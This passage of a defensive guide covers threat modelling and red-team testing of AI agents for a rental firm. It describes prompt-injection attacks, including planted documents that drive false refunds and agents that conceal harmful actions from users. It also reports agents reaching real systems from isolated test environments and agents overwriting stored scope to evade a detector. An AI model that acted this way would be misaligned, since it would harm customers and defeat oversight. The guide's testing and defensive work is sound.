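The foundation has an interest in promoting its own standard, although it calls OpenID Federation only one possible approach. With twelve partners, the rental firm can probably exchange keys directly when it signs each contract. A shared trust anchor becomes more useful when the partners' own suppliers start sending agents the rental firm has never dealt with.

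Signed metadata doesn't help if someone steals the private key. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Every forged token would have passed a signature check until someone withdrew the key.

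#### How revocation travels

Suppose partner A dismisses Dana at 10:00 and disables her account. A's own broker can reject her agents' tokens immediately, but the rental firm won't automatically know that her account is disabled. It can find out in three ways.

Tokens expire without a revocation message. If they last five minutes and none is issued after 10:00, the last one stops working by 10:05. The OpenID Foundation recommends lifetimes of minutes for most agents, but its members have seen companies store tokens that last four months.

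The rental firm can also ask partner A about each token before it acts. This catches a revocation at once, but adds a delay and makes every refund depend on partner A's server. Alternatively, partner A can send a notice whenever it revokes something. These notices are quick but may fail to arrive. The foundation's Shared Signals Framework provides a common format for them.

For the rental firm, five-minute tokens should be enough for reading bookings, but refunds justify a live check. The firm also needs a way to stop work already under way, because its server calls the courier with its own token, which partner A's revocation doesn't affect. Dana's claim could therefore still reach the courier after partner A has withdrawn it.

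The two companies should agree in their contract who notifies whom, and how quickly. Help Net Security reports that under NIST's guidelines on protecting tokens, finalised on 15 September (NIST, 2026), cloud providers and their customers have to coordinate on revoking access and responding to stolen keys. Partner A should also be able to disable one agent without locking out the person it works for, or staff will hesitate to disable the agent.

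### The state of NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has not yet published a standard or a finished guide that the rental firm could require its partners to follow. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began work on the subject in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper consists mostly of questions, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how companies should issue, update and revoke its keys.

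*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a post published on 27 October, sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. These principles largely agree with the broker's design and the OpenID Foundation's advice.

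According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. *Delegation Without Trust* identifies one such gap, the lack of a standard profile for a token that carries narrower permissions at each hop, works only for its holder, expires quickly and is checked outside the model. Existing standards each cover some of these requirements. Transaction Tokens, a proposed standard, would carry the terms of an authorization along a chain of calls, but few products support it yet.

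NIST plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide. The project's official page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists it as soliciting comments and has no draft project description. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI.) A company writing a partner contract today can use the ten principles as a list of topics to cover, but it has to write the technical requirements itself.

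### Valid requests that do harm

An agent can do damage with the authority it has even if every token is correct. Suppose a planted document causes Dana's sub-agent to claim $180 for a generator that arrived on time. The broker will allow the claim because it is within the token's limits, the sub-agent is the token's rightful holder, and the chain leads back to Dana. *Delegation Without Trust* reports that its broker blocks confused-deputy attacks, but a broker of this kind can block only misuse that falls outside the narrowed grant.

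The log will record who made the claim and on whose authority, which helps the rental firm recover the money. But to show that the claim was false, the firm needs evidence from outside the chain, such as the courier's record.

A dishonest partner can also produce genuine approvals for false claims. Suppose the rental firm requires two of partner A's three managers to sign any refund over $500. Partner A can supply both signatures whenever it likes, even though the authority cut appears to be two. It employs all three managers and runs the identity provider that verifies them. The rule therefore doesn't protect the rental firm from partner A, though it does protect partner A from a single rogue manager.

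The rental firm should therefore count independent organisations instead of signatures. The courier's confirmation adds a second organisation, and a location tracker in the machine guards against collusion between the two. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining authenticated sources, narrow permissions and an independent check of the facts, but they did not test the combination.

Sometimes the partner is honest but the person who approves its request has no authority to do so. Eichholtzer rates existing systems as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action but weak at proving that someone is allowed to represent a company. She says the means to confirm that a specific action is within an agent's authority are still "to be built". Until they exist, the rental firm can ask each partner to name its approvers in the contract and to confirm any change of approver through a contact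 the firm already knows.

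## Testing the system against each adversary

Each adversary entry contains a claim that a tester can try to disprove. To test the hostile partner's entry, the firm can give a tester a partner's credential and a goal, then watch the database and the payment ledger.

### A test for each party

A test needs an account with exactly the party's rights, an outcome that must not happen, a budget of attempts, and a record outside the agent that settles whether the outcome happened. For the rental firm, some of the tests might look like this:

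| Adversary | What the tester gets | Forbidden outcome | Budget | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile partner | An API credential for a test partner | Another partner's record in any reply; a refund to an account that didn't pay | As many requests as the firm can afford, up to the 900,000 in the entry | Database log; payment ledger |
| Thief with a partner's key | A copy of the key, on an outside computer | A refund to a new account | The hours the firm usually takes to revoke a key | Token log; payment ledger |
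| Anonymous sender | The public form, with no login | Booking details leaving the firm; any payment | 500 tickets under changing names | Mail server; web gateway; payment ledger |
| Partner and courier together | The partner's credential and control of the tracking tool's replies | A refund for a machine that arrived | 200 claims | Payment ledger, compared with the machines' location trackers |

The tester's rights have to match the adversary's exactly, because a tester on a staff laptop may bypass the gateway that a real partner must go through, or reach a tool that no partner can call. But the tester can know more than the adversary would. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system. One defence they studied relied on a hidden prompt, but the secrecy added little protection. Their automated attack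 beat the defence 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

Before the test, the firm can plant a booking with an invented customer name under another partner. If that name appears in any reply, email or web request made under the tester's credential, the system has failed the test, and nobody has to judge how serious the leak was.

A test that checks only for leaked data will miss other forbidden outcomes. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how OpenAI used an automated attacker, GPT-Red, against an AI-run vending machine in its office. GPT-Red cut one item's price to $0.50, listed an expensive new item at the same price and cancelled another customer's order.

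The anonymous sender's test should also run over two sessions, with the ticket in the first and the clerk's request in the second, because the agent may save a note in between. The firm will probably have to write this test itself, since Chu, whose survey covers papers up to April 2026, found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. The memory tests in *SAFE-Mem* now fill part of that gap.

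#### Taking the verdict from the server

An agent's final answer is poor evidence of what it did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which most attacks had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the answer. In one scenario, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out of its summary and otherwise does what the user asked, so the user would have no reason to suspect anything.

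In nearly all scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions, and in most of them a language model also scored the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results suggest that it took the harmful action about 16% of the time and concealed it in about 53% of those cases, and its published success rate of 8.5% counts only the cases where it did both. A firm that wants to know how often harm occurs needs the 16% figure, because the 8.5% leaves out harmful actions that the model didn't conceal.

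Model-based graders can make mistakes, since text that fools an agent may also fool its grader, and Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable. Even the programmed checks in their human red-teaming competition sometimes failed, and people had to settle the appeals. The firm should keep full server logs of every test so that a person can settle disputed results.

#### Including legitimate work

An agent that refuses every request would pass all the tests in the table. The firm should therefore run ordinary tasks through the same accounts and set a pass mark for them before it sees any results. Some of these tasks should resemble attacks. For example, a partner might really have changed banks, or a customer might paste in a suspicious email and ask whether the firm sent it. The firm again checks the outcome on the server, so a refund task passes if the right amount reached the right account.

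Model makers also check for excessive refusals. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI found no change in over-refusal after it trained its models on GPT-Red's attacks. That result covers OpenAI's own test requests, so it is weak evidence of how a model would handle a tool-hire firm's tickets, where a new bank account may be fraudulent or legitimate.

### Why fixed attack lists overstate safety

The easiest way to test an agent is to run a published list of attacks against it. The results usually look good but can be misleading. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacking 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One model trained to resist injection let through 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but 96% of the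 tuned ones.

One study compared human attackers, an automated search and fixed attacks on 29 scenarios. The human attackers collectively succeeded on all 29, the automated search on 69%, and the fixed attacks on none.

A fixed list of attacks is a poor test partly because developers train and adjust their defences on the same lists, so a good score may show only that the defence recognises the listed attacks. Lists also go out of date, and one collected from weak models is almost no use for testing a strong one. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

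The 95 attacks that the researchers published openly all beat Qwen but failed on every closed model tested, which makes them safe to release. A firm that tested one of those closed models with only these attacks would find a success rate near zero, because all 95 had already failed on it. The researchers offer to evaluate models on their full benchmark on request.

Fixed lists are still useful for catching old faults that return after a change. To find new faults, the firm needs an attacker who sees each result and adapts. That attacker can now be an AI model. Help Net Security reports that GPT-Red, attacking GPT-5.1 in a copy of the same competition's scenarios, succeeded in 84% of those GPT-Red had not trained on, while human testers succeeded in a small share. This reverses the earlier result, although OpenAI ran the comparison on its own model. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so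 deployers have to rely on weaker tools and skilled people.

### Success rates in 2026

Dziemian and colleagues describe a large public competition supported by the UK and US government AI institutes and several model makers. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and every model failed at least some of the time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds between the first quarter of 2026 and August.

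Model makers publish more detailed figures, and Anthropic in particular breaks its results down by number of attempts. The table draws on The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's separate reports on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and results for Opus 5 and its rivals that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Gray Swan, a security company, runs the competition and sells tests to model makers.

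| Model | Attacker or test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models | People in a public competition | 1 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks | 1; 10; 100 | 4.7%; 33.6%; 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
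| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive automated attacker, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan indirect-injection benchmark | 1; 15 | 0.2%; 2.0% | Schneier |
| Muse Spark | The same benchmark | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, direct injection | 1 | 0.05% | Help Net Security |

Resistance to injection attacks is improving. On the Gray Swan indirect-injection benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Anthropic released newer models on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A firm that uses one of them should look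 for that model's own figures.

A model's failure rate can vary widely between attackers. Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of attempts in a competition where many participants were beginners, and in 4.7% on a benchmark of strong attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts, but OpenAI had trained its models on GPT-Red's attacks. Outside attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20% of the time. One test used direct attacks and the other indirect ones, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of training. It still suggests that a model's failure rate against an attacker it was trained on is a poor guide to its rate against others.

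Some of the competition's conditions raise its figures, and others lower them. Unlike most real outsiders, participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they had to plant their text in one place and could not build on the agent's replies.

A hostile partner talks to the agent directly, so it can build on the agent's replies. The closest evidence on this adversary comes from tests in which a user tries to talk a model out of its rules. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes such tests on 15 models. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from the low single digits for single messages to nearly 25% for whole conversations, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest failure rate for conversations, about 8%, but choosing a model by its single-message rate would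 have ruled it out because that rate was relatively high.

A model's settings can also affect how often it fails. Turning on reasoning roughly halved one Grok model's failure rate in conversations, so the firm has to test the configuration it will deploy.

The Opus 5.5 card also gives a reason to test hostile text and hostile users separately. The model resisted injections as well as its predecessor or better, but as an agent without Anthropic's production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Such a model could reduce the firm's risk from strangers' tickets while increasing its risk from a dishonest partner.

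### What zero successes can show

Suppose a tester makes n attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty.

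| Clean attempts | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 20% |
| 129 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 720 | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

So for the 15 pretexts that GPT-5.6 declined in the hotel trials, the true success rate could be as high as 18%. A two-sided 95% interval, which many papers quote, would reach about 22%. The 129 in the table comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. That is a very good result, but attacks could still succeed in as many as one in 43 similar scenarios.

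The partner's entry allows 900,000 requests. To show with 95% confidence that the expected number of successes over that many requests is below one, the firm would need to run about 2.7 million attempts without a single success.

#### Related attempts

Attempts are rarely independent. For Opus 4.5, with a 4.7% chance of success per attempt, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once in 99% of cases, but the reported figure is 63%. Attacks probably succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, so another attempt on the same scenario adds less information than an attempt on a new one.

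Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Claude Code's automatic approval mode. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attack. If all 720 runs were independent, the bound would be 0.42%. If the ten runs of a scenario always went the same way, there would be only 72 separate results and the bound would be about 4%. For cases in between, statisticians use an effective number of trials:

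n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 to 1. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 131 independent runs, which gives a bound of roughly 2.3%. Nobody can estimate ρ from a test with no successes, so a cautious firm should count scenarios rather than runs.

Successful attacks can also be near-copies of one another. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates but still found 63 successful attacks that were small variations on one template. That template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five largest groups of near-copies each came from one participant. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research with a similar warning, that a larger set of attacks may be the same attack repeated. In that research, training on more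 attacks even made agents easier to hijack. The firm should group successful attacks by the weakness they exploit before counting them.

#### An attacker who learns

The bound also assumes that future attempts will resemble the tested ones. A real attacker learns from failures and changes approach, so p can rise during the attack. In the competition, successes against several models began to climb faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had found something that worked and reused it. A test of 3,000 attempts would have missed this increase.

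After the clean result on Claude Code, the security researcher Johann Rehberger designed an attack for that product that succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries, according to Heaton. That rate is far above both 0.42% and 4%. The arithmetic behind those figures was sound for the 72 scenarios and others like them, but it didn't cover an attack as different as Rehberger's.

It helps to treat all the attempts at a scenario as one trial. The firm gives a skilled tester, say, 200 attempts at each of 60 different scenarios, lets them learn as they go, and records how many scenarios they break at least once. If they break none, the upper bound is about 5% of similar scenarios for a tester of similar skill with the same number of attempts. This is much closer to what the test established than "no successes in 12,000 attempts", although it sounds weaker. Results can also look worse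 when counted by scenario instead of by attempt. In the competition, Opus 4.5 failed in only 0.5% of attempts, but it failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

Attack success rates also depend on who is attacking. In the human trials run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without an injection detector, and 23.8% succeeded with one. The rate probably rose because different people tried or because the attackers had more practice by then, since the detector is unlikely to have helped them.

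### Testing a rate or a property

These figures all estimate how often a model gives way to a particular attacker. A rate like this is the wrong measure for some of the firm's claims. For example, the server's code and settings determine whether partner A's credential can ever return partner B's booking, and the firm can check this without a model.

A test program replaces the agent and calls the server directly. With twelve partners and 30 tools, there are 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 ways to use one partner's credential to request another partner's records through one tool. The program can try them all every night, using the planted bookings to recognise a leak. It should also send calls with altered tokens, empty entitlements and randomly generated arguments. A single leaked row disproves the claim, even if the server refused every other call.

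A test run with no failures is stronger evidence here than in a test that measures an attack's success rate, because the server applies the same rule to a call whatever text persuaded the model to make it. But the program can't try every possible argument to the call, so a claim that the rule never fails also needs support from the design, such as a database account that has no right to read the unfiltered tables. The test then checks that the firm implemented that design.

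Property tests can miss leaks when they are incomplete. A program that calls all 30 tools would miss a flaw like Dify's, where conversations left through a monitoring setting. It may also miss a leak that appears only when two partners use the same database connection one after the other, so the calls should overlap and alternate between partners. A broken test account that can read nothing will pass every check, so the test must also confirm that each credential can fetch its own partner's planted booking through every tool.

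Entitlement alone can be too weak a property to test, because the test will pass even if a hijacked session can read far more than its task needs. The firm should also test the task scope, for example by giving the program a token for one of the holding company's subsidiaries and having it request the bookings of the other three.

Rate tests remain the only option where the harm lies in what the agent writes or in a permitted but foolish action. They also show how often the system depends on its outer controls. If the agent asks for a rival's bookings in 40 of 200 attempts and the server refuses all 40, the property held, but one faulty update to the server would expose the data. The log should therefore record refused calls as well as completed ones.

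A single property failure should block a release. A success rate has to be weighed against the damage a successful attack would do, and the firm also needs to estimate how many attacks to expect. If the public form receives 2,000 tickets a month, 20 of them are hostile and up to 5% of those succeed, the firm should expect at most about one bad reply a month. It might accept that if the bad reply is a rude email, but not if it is wrong safety advice about a generator.

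## Keeping the threat model current

A test result applies to the system as it was when it was tested. The rental firm's nightly program may show that the server refused every request for another partner's bookings, but the partners, tools and permissions can all change within a week. A threat model can also become wrong without anyone editing it, because many of its assumptions are about things other people control.

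### Assumptions as records

An assumption in the opening paragraph of a long document is easy to forget, so the firm can keep each assumption as a separate record. The record lists an owner, the evidence for the assumption, a way to check it, a review date and the event that would make it false.

The sample below covers one of the four conditions that tenant isolation depends on: no database connection passes from one partner to another with the old tenant list attached. Baig and colleagues suspect that this condition is the most likely of the four to be broken by a performance improvement. Reusing connections would make the hotel system faster, so an engineer would have a good reason to start doing it.

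| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Each request opens its own database connection, and no other request uses it |
| Owner | Head of the booking platform team |
| Evidence | Code review and a passed test with two partners' requests alternating, both on 16 November 2026 |
| Check | Repeat that test every night; raise an alert if the connection-reuse setting changes |
| Review date | 15 February 2027 |
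| Event that would make it false | Someone turns on connection reuse, or a new service connects to the database |
| Parts to redo if it fails | The hostile partner's entry; the tenant-isolation tests |

The head of the platform team owns this record because they would approve the change that breaks the assumption, while a security analyst might hear about it only afterwards. For risks that an organisation accepts, the *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a ten-phase guide built on the MAESTRO layers, also requires a named owner and recommends including business managers as well as technical staff.

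The evidence field should describe what somebody observed. If reviewers can't see a product's source code, then under the guide they treat each control as planned rather than implemented, unless a supplier's attestation or an outside audit shows that it exists. The rental firm would have to treat the controls in the courier's tracking tool this way.

The event that prompts a review of the threat model should be recognisable when it happens. For example, "someone turns on connection reuse" could appear word for word in a change request, whereas "the risk changes" is too vague to prompt anyone.

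Most of the records come from the adversary entries, since each exclusion in an entry is an assumption. Seven entries with four exclusions each would produce 28 records, which a small team can maintain.

### Events that reopen the model

If every change led to a full review, staff would probably stop reporting small changes. The firm can avoid this by deciding in advance which parts each kind of event could invalidate:

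| Event | Example at the rental firm | Parts to redo | Parts that can usually stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New party | A partner's subcontractor starts sending requests | Its row in the party list; its adversary entry and tests; joint entries for actions that are hard to reverse | Other parties' separate entries |
| New credential type | Partners move from static keys to holder-bound tokens | The thief's entry; the revocation plan | Entries for relayed text and hijacked agents |
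| New tool | The agent can change delivery addresses | The tool's trust boundaries; the goals of every party that can influence it; its property tests | Records about how partners sign in |
| Wider entitlement | A holding company's credential gains a subsidiary | Reach; task-scope tests; volume limits | The inventory of text channels |
| Shared memory | Two agents start using the same notes | Text channels; source labels; forbidden permission pairs; two-session tests | Records about credentials |
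| Model upgrade | The provider retires the current version | Success-rate tests; ordinary tasks; every entry that counts the model's resistance | Server rules that don't depend on the model |
| Protocol revision | The booking system adopts a new version of MCP | Every record that relies on a changed feature | The party list and the attackers' goals |
| Incident elsewhere | Another company's agent leaks data through its monitoring service | Any record that makes the assumption that failed there | Everything else |

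The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* divides the work in a similar way. After a code change to a control, the reviewer only has to confirm that the control still works. A new component requires reviewing the architecture and all eight later phases again, so the guide suggests a checklist for skipping whatever the component doesn't affect. Its update triggers include new agents, tools and regulations, as well as incidents and near misses, but not model upgrades or wider permissions, which can both happen without any change to the firm's code.

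Wider permissions are easy to miss because nothing breaks. Suppose the holding company buys a fifth subsidiary with 900 bookings, and an administrator adds it to the company's existing credential. A hijacked session can then reach 3,400 bookings instead of 2,500. The entitlement tests still pass, because the server is supposed to return the records of every tenant the credential covers.

A new model may resist attacks less well than the old one, so the firm should use the provider's retirement date for the old model as the review date for every entry that relies on that model's resistance.

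The firm learns most from another company's incident by asking which assumption failed. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had reached real outside systems from environments that were supposed to be isolated. Anthropic's cases dated back to April, and it disclosed them at the end of July, so an isolation assumption can apparently fail well before anyone notices. The rental firm makes a similar assumption when it gives a tester a partner's credential. Before each round of tests, somebody should check that assumption by trying to send one cent from the test account to a real one.

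### MCP's July revision as a maintenance case

The July 2026 revision of MCP shows how a protocol change can affect another organisation's threat model. The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry project whose contributors include staff from Google, IBM, NVIDIA and Anthropic. Its paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) sorts nearly forty threats into twelve categories and covers the MCP revisions of June and November 2025. The coalition's governing board approved the paper on 8 January.

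The paper describes each connection between a client and a server as a "dedicated, stateful session". In the protocol's November revision, the client opened with a handshake to exchange protocol versions and capabilities with the server. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client attached to every later request. The July revision removed the handshake and the session ID. Each request now carries its own protocol version and capabilities, and any copy of the server can answer it. Issue 106 in the coalition's GitHub repository is a request to review the paper's session guidance.

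A reviewer can trace the effects by searching the paper for statements that rely on a feature that MCP has removed, changed or deprecated:

| January paper | After the July revision | What the rental firm should check |
|---|---|---|
| Each connection is a stateful session | MCP has no sessions; a server can issue handles, which the model passes back | Partner A's handle fails with partner B's token |
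| Attackers may steal or reuse session identifiers | MCP's session ID is gone, but handles carry a similar risk | Handles are random, expire and belong to one user |
| Client and server negotiate capabilities at the start | The client states its capabilities in every request | No permission depends on what a client states about itself |
| Support for Roots helps confine file access | MCP has deprecated Roots | File limits still hold without it |
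| Servers that can't register in advance with an identity provider use dynamic registration | MCP has deprecated dynamic registration for its clients | Which programs still register this way |
| A server can ask the user to confirm an action | The answer now arrives with a repeat of the original request | The refund that the server pays is the one the user confirmed |

The Roots feature lets a client specify which folders a server should work in. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* suggests replacing Roots with tool parameters, resource addresses or server settings. A tool parameter would be a poor choice for a security limit, because the model would fill it in, just as it filled in the tenant field.

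#### Confirmations and handles

The change to user confirmation is easy to overlook because the revision kept the feature. When a refund needs confirmation, the server now replies with a question and a block of saved state. The client collects the user's answer, then resends the original request with the answer and the state attached.

Suppose the state contains the amount, and a hostile client changes it from $180 to $1,800 after the user confirms. A server that doesn't verify the returned state will pay $1,800. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, note that MCP warns developers to verify this state but does not prescribe a method. The firm could sign the state, or look up the amount in its own database. All three researchers work for Akamai, which sells security products for MCP, and they wrote before the final release.

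Another problem with handles is that the model can see them, so planted text can lead it to choose the wrong one. The Model Context Protocol project's release post presents this visibility as an advantage, since the model can reason about handles and combine them across tools. Checking who owns the handle does not prevent a hijacked agent from adding an excavator to another of the same partner's unfinished bookings, so the firm has to tie the handle to the current task.

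The project also removed a function for listing running tasks because it "can’t be scoped safely without sessions". The firm should look for similar functions in its own software, such as one that returns every draft booking from the current session.

#### Uses of sessions that nobody had written down

Sessions also served purposes that might be missing from a threat model. Madabhushi (2026), in *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?*, writes that remote servers had long "quietly depended on" them. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a team at Hugging Face that first ran its server without sessions, then began using session IDs to track which clients made which calls. If the rental firm had grouped requests this way to detect a partner copying its price list, that monitoring could stop working after the upgrade without an error message.

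The coalition's description was already too strong in January. *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) explains that the November revision required the handshake but let each server decide whether to issue a session ID or keep any state. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, argues that sessions had "not converged on a consistent meaning across clients" after more than a year. One hazard, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, was that two conversations could share state on a server, so instructions from one influenced the other. A firm could have found this problem before July by testing its own server.

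#### What the old paper could not cover

Searching for outdated statements does not reveal new risks. *Key Changes* lists at least two features that the rental firm would have to add to its model:

- Servers now mark certain results, including the contents of resources, as "public" or "private" for caching. If the firm exposes bookings as resources and marks one "public" by mistake, a shared cache could give partner A's booking to partner B without consulting the server.
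- When a connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client must send the request again with a new ID. A server that recognises duplicates only by request ID could pay the same refund twice, so the firm should use its own claim number.

Zavodchik and colleagues add that clients can attach unsigned metadata to almost any message. A hostile client could use it to claim to be an administrator, and a server that doesn't verify the claim might accept it.

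Prompt injection, poisoned tool descriptions and stolen access tokens do not depend on sessions, so the firm can keep most of what it took from the January paper. It should also keep the threats involving stolen session IDs as long as its server accepts the older revision, because an attacker may be able to choose which revision to use.

The project published a release candidate on 21 May and the final version on 28 July, so companies had about ten weeks to prepare. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US signals intelligence agency, came out in May, before the final version. Firms that rely on it should check which of its recommendations depend on the older design. MCP's new policy sets a minimum of twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so Roots should remain until at least 28 July 2027. Any record that depends on Roots needs a review date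 before then.

### Checks that compare the model with the system

A program can find some assumptions that no longer hold by comparing the firm's written lists with the running system. The hotel software relies on a hand-maintained list of the database tables its agents may read. For each table, the list gives the column that identifies the hotel, whether that column contains text, and whether the table uses soft deletion (marking rows as deleted but leaving them in place).

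When Baig and colleagues compared this list with the live database, they found three wrong settings. One was dangerous because it marked a table as not using soft deletion when it did, so queries returned deleted rows as current. The hotel filter still applied, so this error did not expose one hotel's data to another. At the rental firm, however, a similar mistake could lead the agent to reveal contact details that a customer had asked a partner to delete.

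The comparison is now part of every test run and makes 84 checks. Baig and colleagues compare a description maintained by hand to a cache, a stored copy that can go out of date. They write that a cache nobody validates will eventually cause a bug.

The rental firm could run similar comparisons every night:

- the party list against the accounts and credentials that actually exist
- the approved tools and their descriptions against what each server currently offers
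- the number of records each credential can reach against the number at the last review
- the approved web addresses against the expiry dates of their domains
- the model version in the logs against the version in the adversary entries

When the party list and the actual permissions differ, a person should decide which is wrong. Suppose an administrator gives partner A access to partner B's bookings by mistake. If the program copies the new permission into the party list, the two will match and the mistake will look approved. Baig and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their system, which checks that a permission has a valid format but not whether the administrator should have granted it.

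The checks can also be faulty. In an earlier version of the hotel project, some tests recorded a fixed verdict whatever the query returned, so they could never fail. The researchers also wrote a program to detect agents that had altered their stored scope. It looked for a changed file location and caught only 5 of the 12 agents, because the other 7 had overwritten the original file. They found all 12 once they checked which hotel was in force for each call. The rental firm should occasionally create a fault on purpose, such as a test account missing from the party list, and confirm that the nightly check reports it.

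### Threat modelling in the build pipeline

Some tools analyse the code itself whenever a programmer proposes a change. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026), an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, describes one such tool, an open-source scanner called TITO. It searches code for calls to language models, tools and memories, traces how data moves between them, and assigns the threats it finds to MAESTRO's layers. It then posts a report on the pull request, the page where colleagues review the change, and can block the change if a threat is severe enough.

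In one example, the scanner analysed an agent with five tools in about three seconds and found 24 assets (such as databases and secrets), 169 data flows and nine threats. The most important finding was a path from a user's chat message, through the model, to tools that could run commands and query the database, with no permission check along the way. An ordinary scanner might have reported the command and the query as separate faults without connecting either to the chat message.

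TITO can also show only the threats that a change adds or materially alters, so reviewers don't have to reread old findings. Programmers would also get the report sooner than with a yearly review. If a programmer gives the rental agent a tool for changing delivery addresses, the report would appear while the programmer still remembers the code and before any partner can use the tool.

But code analysis covers only three of MAESTRO's seven layers. Leath and Huang write that the others, including deployment, monitoring and the surrounding ecosystem of users and agents, will require information from the running system. The scanner also can't yet warn that a whole threat model is outdated, and the article describes adding that warning as the next step.

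Many of the events that reopen the rental firm's model would therefore produce an empty report. In release 2, the firm could open its agent to twelve partners by issuing credentials, without changing the agent's code. The scanner would also not detect that a partner had replaced its ordinary software with an agent, that a supplier had edited a tool description on its own server, or that clerks had started pasting in customers' emails. The short report also leaves out old threats, so it would omit one that the firm accepted when only staff used the agent and that has since become serious.

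To cover these cases, the firm could use its forms for signing a partner, granting a permission and buying a tool to ask whether the change adds a party, a source of text or an action. It would forward any "yes" to whoever maintains the threat model.

Steven Leath created TITO and Ken Huang created MAESTRO, so both have an interest in seeing TITO and MAESTRO succeed. They write that teams using the scanner "consistently report a measurable behavioral shift", but give no measurements. The article also assigns tool execution to Layer 3 in one place and Layer 4 in another, so a firm should judge a finding by the path it describes rather than its layer.

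### Scheduled and event-driven review

The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, which a group of practitioners published in 2020, favours continuous refinement over a single delivery and recommends updating the analysis as the design changes. This supports event-driven review, but a firm that relies on events alone will miss any change that nobody recognises as relevant to security.

The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* combines the two approaches. It calls for a review after major releases and security incidents, and at least every quarter for high-risk systems. For risks that remain after the firm has applied its controls, it recommends reviewing critical ones monthly, high ones quarterly, medium ones every six months and low ones yearly.

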